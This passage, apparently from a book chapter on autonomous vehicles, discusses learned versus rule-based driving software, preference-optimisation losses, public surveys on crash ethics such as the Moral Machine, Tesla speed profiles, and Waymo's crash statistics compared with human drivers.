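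Bagnell accepts that such inspection has limits, and that engineers should not expect to trace every prediction to its cause. A human driver, too, can say "I thought the light was red" without being able to explain why. Still, traffic law suggests good places to divide the driving problem, because it already names many of the things that matter.

### End-to-end models and preference pairs

An end-to-end driving model is a single network that takes in camera images, navigation commands and the car's speed, and outputs a path. It first learns by imitating expert drivers. Yang and colleagues explain that imitation is not reliable enough, because small errors accumulate. For example, a truck 2.6 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.55 metres to spare on each side. If it points half a degree off course at 25 metres per second, it drifts sideways at 0.22 metres per second and crosses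 the line in two and a half seconds. Experts correct such errors early, so recordings of their driving rarely show how to recover from one.

Developers therefore train the model further. One way is to use rewards like those in the previous chapter. Another is direct preference optimisation, which needs only pairs of paths with one marked as better. For each pair, training reduces the loss

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

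w is the preferred path and l the rejected one. π₀ is the probability that the original imitation model gives a path in that scene, and π is the probability that the model gives it now. σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model, and β controls the strength of the preference update. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from l towards w, relative to the original model.

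Suppose someone marks "ease off first" as better than "take the gap". The table shows the loss before training and for two possible results of training, with β = 1.

| Model | Ease off first | Take the gap | All other paths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| One possible result | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Another possible result | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

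The model in the last row has the lowest loss but may drive the worst. It has almost stopped taking the gap, but it is also half as likely as before to ease off. It gives 88% of the probability to paths that nobody compared. The loss doesn't reflect this shift because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two marked paths have changed relative to each other.

One remedy is to keep training the model to imitate people as well. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a related loss on preference pairs and adds a term that penalises the model for giving a low probability to what the human did. The pairs come from a simulator, where a person watches the car drive with its predicted path drawn on the screen and takes over if that path leads to a crash. The method assumes that the person would prefer the same correction at each of the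 next few predicted positions, so predicting five steps ahead yields five pairs from one intervention, all at positions the car never reached.

Looking further ahead covers more dangerous positions, but the borrowed correction becomes less appropriate. A sharp left turn may be correct now but put the car in a ditch two seconds later. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the human. The limit is looser if the comparisons cover the wrong positions or contain the wrong corrections, so the best number of steps to look ahead balances these two errors. They tested the method on simulated driving and robot arms, with both people and trained programs as the expert. It learned faster and needed fewer demonstrations than an earlier method based on interventions.

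Preference pairs can also hide a safety problem, because the better of two paths may still be dangerous. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, ask people to compare stretches of behaviour in pairs and to label each stretch as safe or unsafe. Their algorithm then looks for the policy that best fits the comparisons while satisfying a constraint based on the safety labels. In simulated control tasks, it did better than methods that had access to the true rewards and safety costs.

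This approach resembles Aurora's division between rules and style, except that the system learns both parts from examples. Its safety constraint is an average over the labelled data, so a policy could satisfy it and still do something terrible on rare occasions. By contrast, a fixed rule applies to every decision, provided the system recognises the situation.

### Answers to Aurora's criticism

Supporters of end-to-end models see the named predictions as a weakness. Yang and colleagues, who are academics rather than developers, attribute the models' popularity partly to "reducing reliance on hand-engineered intermediate interfaces". If one part of the software passes only positions and speeds to the next, it discards everything else the camera recorded, such as another driver glancing over their shoulder before changing lanes. A single network can learn to use that glance even if no engineer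 thought of it. Yang and colleagues also credit these models with "stronger adaptability to complex driving scenarios".

Bagnell writes that Aurora built, fielded and extensively tested its own end-to-end systems, and that the experience helped shape its present design. However, he gives no results from those tests, so nobody outside the company can judge how large the difference between the two approaches was or whether it would persist with the larger models of 2026. Yang and colleagues list limited testing on real vehicles among the open problems for end-to-end models that have had further training, so the evidence for those models is also thin.

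The two designs are more alike than the argument suggests. Urmson predicted that systems sold as end-to-end would not stay end-to-end in practice, and some of the methods in the survey support his prediction. In one, developers leave the trained network unchanged. It produces several candidate paths, and a separate program chooses the one with the highest score, which is the same cycle of proposing and ranking that Aurora uses. Another method, DriveDPO, builds its preference pairs from rule-based safety scores as well as similarity to human driving, so that the model learns to avoid paths that look human but are unsafe. Bagnell points out that some people use "end-to-end" for systems with distinct parts, as long as training can adjust all the parts together.

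The two designs still differ in when a rule takes effect. A rule that only shapes the training data makes a violation less likely, while a rule that the truck checks before each decision can exclude it. For a rule like stopping at red lights, the check seems clearly better, and a developer could add it to either design.

### How many trucks, and where

Aurora began commercial runs between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in May 2025. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that a couple of weeks later the truck maker PACCAR asked for observers to return to the cabs. PACCAR was concerned about prototype parts, according to Trucking Dive. Aurora kept calling the trucks "driverless" because its system still did all the driving, as Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Launches Driverless Runs Between Fort Worth and El Paso* (2025) explains. Counts of Aurora's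 driverless trucks or miles therefore include some with a person on board.

On 29 July 2026, Urmson told analysts that 25 trucks were operating. A handful were new International trucks that Aurora had bought and fitted out without PACCAR. Any trucks then running with an empty cab were probably among these, because PACCAR had said the day before that it did not yet plan to remove people from its autonomous trucks, and Volvo's driverless runs were due to start in early 2027. Urmson expected to have 20 to 25 of the International trucks by the end of September, and a couple of hundred trucks in total by the end of the year.

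The trucks' domain has grown quickly. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) lists four software releases since April 2025, which covered, in order, the Dallas to Houston route, night driving, the route to El Paso, and a wider area of the southern United States, including customers' own sites. By July 2026 the network had 10 routes, according to AutoTechInsight's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks for 10 US Sun Belt routes*.

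Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) reports that fog, rain and heavy winds kept the fleet off the road about 40% of the time in 2025. Few haulage companies can run a business on trucks that stop that often, so Aurora had a strong commercial reason to widen the domain. Aurora says its newer software can handle these conditions safely.

California issued Aurora and a rival, Kodiak, its first permits to test autonomous trucks, Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued to repeal the rules that allow such testing. Systems like Aurora's learn driving skill from truck drivers' demonstrations, but those demonstrations don't show whether the drivers think the system should replace them.

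The learned style seems considerate. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes one Aurora truck letting several cars in from a ramp in heavy traffic, and another changing lanes to leave room for a truck on the shoulder. Neither honked, because the trucks can't honk on their own. Aurora says they don't need to, since they detect hazards early. This limit prevents them from honking in annoyance, but also from honking to warn a driver drifting into their lane.

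### The published safety evidence

Aurora had driven 440,000 miles autonomously by June 2026, according to Paxton. That is about 1,800 one-way trips between Dallas and Houston. In early 2026, when the total was 250,000 miles, the company reported no collisions attributable to the Aurora Driver. The claim leaves out collisions that Aurora attributes to someone else. That may be fair, but a human driver can often avoid a crash that would have been another person's fault, and the people in the other vehicle would want the truck to do so too.

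Bagnell also reports a test in which Aurora took reports of tractor-trailer accidents from 2018 to 2022, simulated the fatal collisions relevant to its Dallas to Houston route, and concluded that none would have happened with its system driving. This is useful evidence about the mistakes that people make, but it can't reveal crashes that a machine would cause and a person would avoid, because those never led to an accident report.

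The company has also published the framework of its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* describes a 75-page safety report that Aurora released before its launch in Texas. Aurora says it shares its safety work "transparently" with regulators, customers and the public.

Aurora's posts on its AI explain the architecture and cite a patent, but they don't list the fixed rules, reveal how the learned reward weighs one thing against another, or report how often the people who label scenes disagree. An outsider therefore can't check which parts of the traffic code Aurora turned into rules, or how much time the truck will give up to leave another driver more space.

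Crashes are easier to follow than traffic violations. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the companies it names to report certain crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In 2026, NHTSA moved to reinstate the reporting with modifications. But if a truck ran a red light on an empty road, there would be no crash to report. Airliners broadcast every resolution advisory to anyone with a receiver, and driverless trucks have no equivalent. This gap matters because driverless vehicles can break even a clear traffic rule in service, as Waymo found when its robotaxis passed stopped school buses.

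## Asking people how a car should drive

The expert drivers who supplied Aurora's driving style never said what they wanted from a truck, but other researchers have asked the public how a driverless vehicle should behave. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

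In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these choices, made by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. They wanted to know, before manufacturers and governments settled on ethical rules, which ones the public would accept.

### From clicks to average effects

Visitors get dilemmas in sets of 13. One is entirely random. The other twelve test six attributes, two dilemmas for each: the characters' age, gender, fitness, social status and species, and how many there are. Every dilemma also randomly varies which group the car will hit if it does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. About 26 million combinations are possible.

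For each attribute, the researchers calculated an average effect. This is the proportion of groups with the attribute that people chose to spare, minus the proportion of groups without it. Suppose 400 people each choose between a child and an old man. For half of them the car will spare the child by staying on course, and for the other half it has to swerve. These invented figures match two of the real results:

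| | Spared the child | Spared the old man |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course spares the child | 155 | 45 |
| Swerving spares the child | 143 | 57 |

People spared the child in 298 of the 400 choices, or 74.5%, and the old man in 25.5%, so the average effect of being young is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. In the same choices, 155 + 57 = 212 people, or 53%, stayed on course and 47% swerved, so the average effect of staying on course is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. The two effects can be separated because staying on course spared the child in half the choices and the old man in the other half. If staying on course had always spared the child, nobody could tell whether people wanted to save children or just disliked swerving.

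The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas people see. The website nearly always set younger characters against older ones. Awad and colleagues point out that if half the dilemmas had set similar groups against each other, the effect of age would have been about half as large, even if people's preferences were the same.

People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally, and only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course. When the researchers compared single characters with an ordinary adult, people favoured a baby in a pushchair most, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and favoured a criminal less than a dog.

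To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 players and grouped those with similar sets of effects. Three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Examples | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Closer to the other two on most attributes than they were to each other |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young |
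| Southern | Latin America, France | Stronger preference for the young, for women and for the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

People in countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare someone who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. Differences between individuals mattered less. Nearly half a million players reported their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion in a survey, and grouping them by any of these did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

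### Objections to the Moral Machine

The players chose to take part, and about 70% of them were men. Most were in their 20s or 30s and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data, and only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. They admit that this assumes, for example, that older women who played the game think like older women who didn't. They also argue that their players resemble the people most likely to adopt driverless cars. This defence is weak because a car's choices also affect pedestrians who will never own one.

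Players also had no way to say that an attribute shouldn't count. The psychologists Bigman and Gray asked a different sample whether cars should save children, save elderly people or treat their lives equally, and about 80% chose equality. Awad and colleagues object in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. With more neutral wording, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. But even a 27-point fall from 80% would leave a majority for equality.

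The reply also reports that 585,531 players, after their 13 dilemmas, used sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. Most still favoured the young. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's own choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was the same among players who moved it. Social status was the one clear exception. In the dilemmas, people had tended to save executives over homeless people, but on the slider the most common answer was to treat them equally.

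Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people express when asked, and revealed preferences, which their behaviour implies. The Moral Machine's choices are hypothetical, so strictly speaking they are all stated preferences. Even so, the gap over status suggests that a reward function inferred from people's choices may contain a bias that the same people would reject if they saw it written down.

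Every outcome in the game is certain. Awad and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Uncertainty can change which choice people prefer. Suppose staying on course has a 30% chance of killing three pedestrians, and swerving is sure to kill one passenger. Staying on course would then kill 0.9 people on average, and swerving would kill one. Someone who would swerve to save three people from certain death might well not swerve here, and we can't find that out from the game.

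Critics also say that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which itself uses such dilemmas, accepts that they exaggerate the choices cars will face. It recommends studying everyday questions, such as how aggressively a car should overtake or whether it may speed for a passenger with a connection to catch. Awad and colleagues reply that society has to agree on an answer in advance, however rare the cases are. Keeling (2019) also rejects the argument from rarity in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. Both replies justify having a rule for these dilemmas, but neither shows that a developer should spend much effort on it compared with overtaking.

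The last objection is to treating majority opinion as a guide to what is right. *Machine Ethics* points out that nobody would accept a school curriculum that taught children to imitate the majority. Awad and colleagues themselves say that policymakers may overrule the public, but should expect a backlash when a car kills a child to save someone older. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a compromise, favoured by several scholars, that combines the moral intuitions of ordinary people with the judgement of experts.

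### The German rules

Germany had already left the question to experts. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. They spent ten months on the work and tried out self-driving cars. Their report is BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). In the wording given by iMOVE Australia, it prohibits "any distinction between individuals based on personal features", including age, gender and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable.

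| What Moral Machine players preferred | What the German rules say |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Required |
| More lives over fewer | Programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable |
| The young over the old | Forbidden |
| Women over men, the fit over the unfit | Forbidden |

(Engineering News' *What's right and what's wrong in a world where machines drive us* is the source for the second row.)

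The commission and the players therefore disagree most sharply about children. The commission's rule has the practical advantage that a car can't misjudge anyone's age if it never estimates it. The rule also fits what most people chose when Bigman and Gray offered equality as an option. It covers only unavoidable accidents, so a car may still slow down more for a child on the pavement than for an adult, because a child is more likely to run into the road.

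A car affects other people's safety mostly through ordinary driving, long before any crash. The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), written by a group of experts, covers fairness as well as road safety. According to Reed (2021), the report makes twenty recommendations, and its first-named author is Bonnefon, who also worked on the Moral Machine.

The problem of sharing risk fairly is easiest to see with a cyclist on a narrow road. Suppose the car has three options, with risks in deaths per billion manoeuvres:

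| Option | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the passengers | Total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, leaving 1 metre | 6 | 1 | 7 | None |
| Pass, leaving 1.5 metres, closer to oncoming traffic | 4 | 4 | 8 | None |
| Wait behind the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 seconds |

If the car has to pass, leaving 1 metre minimises the total risk but puts six-sevenths of it on the cyclist. Sharing the risk equally would mean leaving 1.5 metres. Waiting is safest for everyone, but a car that converts everything into money may not wait. At $11.6 million per life, the US figure that Knox and colleagues cite, avoiding five deaths per billion is worth about 6 cents. The car would pass as soon as its passengers' time was worth more than about $10 an hour, even though they would get all of the time saved while the cyclist bore most of the risk.

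### Cars that people want others to buy

People may also approve of a rule but not want it in their own car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces the paper with notes.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. The third asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone such as a family member and to rate how likely they would be to buy two kinds of car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

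In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different programs. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy. This is a social dilemma, because people would like others to have the self-sacrificing car but have a reason not to own one themselves.

Regulation is the usual remedy for a social dilemma, but most people in the surveys opposed it here. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that, by delaying safer cars, regulation might cause more deaths than it prevented. If driverless cars prevented 9,000 deaths a year and self-sacrificing programs prevented another 50, the programs would need 180 years to make up for the lives lost to a one-year delay.

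That argument depends on how well people's answers predict what they would do. The surveys date from 2015, when nobody could buy such a car, and the researchers warn that opinion might change. Whether people would buy one also matters less for robotaxis, since passengers only decide whether to ride.

### Riders who misjudge their own driving

For everyday driving, people often assume that a car should copy its owner. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course with tasks such as changing lanes and turning at junctions. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car repeated some of the tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks so that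 the students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

The researchers scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through turns. The students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended to believe that the style they preferred was their own, and this belief had little to do with how they had driven.

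The sample was tiny, and the simulator was a projection screen, so participants could not feel the car brake. But if the finding holds more widely, it is a problem for methods that infer a reward from demonstrations. A demonstration may show how someone drives without showing how they want to be driven, and comparisons between rides would be better evidence of that preference. Aurora partly avoids the problem by learning from experts instead of passengers, though it must then assume that the experts' style suits everyone else.

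Researchers have since built cars that adapt to the individual. The 2025 method with a penalty for idling, described earlier, lets the user change the weights on different goals while the car is driving. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people driving through 20 simulated scenarios and trained a model to summarise each driver's habits. A rider can also give an instruction such as "I'm in a rush", which a language model converts into weights on safety, efficiency and comfort, and into settings such as a preferred speed. An aggressive instruction raises the efficiency weight and the preferred speed. In user studies, people could recognise each driver's style in the results. Basu and colleagues' experiment makes it less clear that riders want a car that drives as they do.

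The instruction can also change the definition of safety. The car earns its safety reward if the time to a collision, at present speeds, stays above a threshold that depends on the instruction. Suppose the car is 20 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 8 metres per second, so it would hit them in 2.5 seconds. The car loses the reward if the threshold is 3 seconds, but keeps it if a passenger's instruction to hurry lowers the threshold to 2 seconds, although the cyclist is in the same danger. It would be better to let passengers adjust comfort but keep the safety threshold the same for everyone.

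Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, tried to use people's brain activity instead of asking them questions. They recorded 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator, where the car in front sometimes braked without warning. A sudden event produces a characteristic peak in brain activity about a third of a second later. The researchers trained a network to predict this peak from the camera's view, then penalised a simulated car for getting into situations that would produce it. The car became better at avoiding collisions. However, the peak measures surprise or difficulty, which is only part of what people care about, and the recordings came only from drivers, not from people outside the car.

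### Sloth, Mad Max and everyone else

Tesla already lets drivers choose a driving style. Its Full Self-Driving system, which the driver must supervise, has five "speed profiles" that range from Sloth to Mad Max. According to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the profile determines how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. Drivers could once set their own maximum speed, but Tesla removed that option in 2025. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated in August 2026 that it would not return, and said the company was working to fit the system to each driver's preferences.

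Many owners were unhappy with this. Some found the Standard profile too fast, while others said even Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. The profiles could also change with each software update. Some owners said they often had to take over because the speed was wrong. The owner also pays any speeding fine, and *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* (Richman, 2026) describes a driver in Colorado who blamed the system for his fine.

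People outside the car cannot choose its driving profile. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, reports that when a Belgian road-safety group tested the system around Brussels, the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. In November, Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, also reported study results that included speeding, overtaking bicycles and misreading road signs.

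A small increase in speed can matter much more to a pedestrian than to the rider. Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h, the car stops after about 9 metres. At 40 km/h, it hits the child at about 28 km/h. Over a 500-metre zone, the higher speed saves the rider 15 seconds. Even an accurate survey of riders would measure only how much they value those 15 seconds.

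A speed limit is one way to give everyone else a say, since it applies whatever the rider prefers. Regulators have sometimes enforced such rules on the software itself. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove a feature that let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 the agency was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. If the allegation is true, responsibility is easier to assign than in Colorado, because a robotaxi's passenger isn't supervising the car.

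## Waymo robotaxis: the crash record and the stopped school buses

One way to check driverless cars in service is to count their crashes. Waymo's robotaxis are the best fleet for this because Waymo publishes how far they drive with nobody at the wheel. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way, with a much better crash record than human drivers. But they also repeatedly and illegally drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo had deployed a fix.

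### How many miles it takes

People care most about deaths, but deaths are so rare that a clean record proves little at first. If a fleet causes λ deaths per mile on average, the probability of no deaths in n miles is exp(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true death rate is below about 3/n per mile. If the rate were higher, n miles of driving would lead to at least one death more than 95% of the time.

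In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles of driving. To show that its fleet has no higher a death rate, an operator would need 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in 2016, when no company had driven anywhere near that distance without a human at the wheel.

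A single death makes the requirement much larger:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Showing that a fleet is twice as safe as human drivers would take 550 million miles, even with no deaths at all.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. If we treated each release as a new driver, the count would restart with each update. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, and points out that studies of features such as automatic emergency braking also pool different versions. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect on safety, but the average can hide a fault in the newest release.

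Minor crashes are much more common than severe ones, so it takes fewer miles to detect a difference in how often they happen. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two least severe classes of crash.

### The record to June 2026

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

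| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. For example, 55 fewer serious crashes is a reduction of 94.8%, so the expected number was 58 and three happened. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution. They allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact.)

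Luck can't explain differences this large, so any serious doubt has to be about whether the human figure is right. The results by city show how much depends on it. These are crashes with any injury, per million miles:

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
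| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies little from city to city, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the human rate in Phoenix. Most of the variation in the last column therefore comes from the human rate.

The type of crash matters too. The next table gives the number of crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction |
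|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes fell the least, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

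Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed for a comparison. The national rate is also a crude standard for city streets because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful test. It does not report deaths separately, but includes them in the three crashes in the "serious injury or death" row.

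### Making the human figure comparable

Operators of driverless cars have to report collisions that most people would never mention to the police. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Waymo therefore bases its main comparison with human drivers on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which human crash records cover more reliably.

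People also don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any injury" crashes to include them. A police-reported rate of 2.56 crashes per million miles becomes 2.56 / 0.68 ≈ 3.77, the figure Waymo uses. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those comparisons may slightly understate the human rates.

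The next adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A robotaxi that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. With 3 crashes per million miles, it would look slightly worse than human drivers against the 2.8 average and much better against the 4.8 benchmark, which is fairer because it compares driving in the same places. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each area into small map cells and weighting the human crash rates by where its own cars drive.

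The comparison also has to use crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with 1.9 would make the company look nearly twice as bad as it should.

The benchmark still can't adjust for higher crash rates late at night, because nobody has local figures for how far people drive at each hour. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

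The benchmark is also an average of everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating that average shows that replacing typical drivers with Waymo would reduce crashes, but many passengers would want a robotaxi to drive better than a sober, attentive person. Insurance data allow a somewhat stricter comparison, with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

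### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used a different method for its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

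That left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles. Collision Repair Mag reports 900,509 crashes in 222 billion miles for human drivers, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 76%, again allowing only for chance in Waymo's count.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the reduction was largest in Phoenix (76%), followed by Los Angeles (71%) and San Francisco (35%). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The Austin figure means very little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had two or three crashes over that distance.

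In San Francisco, the IIHS figure differs from the 90% reduction Waymo claims. Waymo counts only crashes with injuries, while IIHS also counts crashes that only damaged vehicles. IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without weighting by neighbourhood. If Waymo operated mostly in the busiest parts, this comparison would make its cars look worse than they were.

There were no deaths in the IIHS data. By the 3/n rule, 50 million miles without a death shows only that the death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, an upper limit more than five times the national average.

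Teoh and colleagues accept that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Their main complaint is about the data. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, no federal rule requires other companies to publish theirs, and reading every crash description will soon be impractical.

To work around the lack of mileage, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the kinds of crashes that driverless vehicles and human drivers have, rather than how many. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

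Jang also found that empty cars complicate injury comparisons. About 52% of driverless crashes happened when the car had no passenger, so nobody inside could be injured. In Jang's severity comparison, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

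Waymo's answer is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer, and the low number of injured pedestrians and cyclists also supports it, since an empty car can still injure people outside it.

A weakness that is harder to answer is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and their wording can influence readers. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the driverless vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified it as the striking vehicle from the text in only seven. Jang used the damage records for the rear-end result. Human readers may do better than the model, but the IIHS findings on who contributed most to a crash rely on the same kind of text.

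Other critics question what the figures cover. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on premapped urban roads, and Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats comparisons that include mileage as stronger evidence than raw incident counts, though still dependent on the benchmark and the driving conditions. Even a perfect comparison of crashes would omit traffic violations that don't cause a crash.

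### Checks before release

Crash statistics come too late to help Waymo decide whether a new version of the software is fit to use. Waymo therefore evaluates each version before using it, against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle's design, how it drives and how the company operates it. In a separate safety case, Waymo explains why this process is good enough. It later uses the crash record to check both the evaluation and the safety case.

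Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also compares its collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, which is a higher standard than the average human driver.

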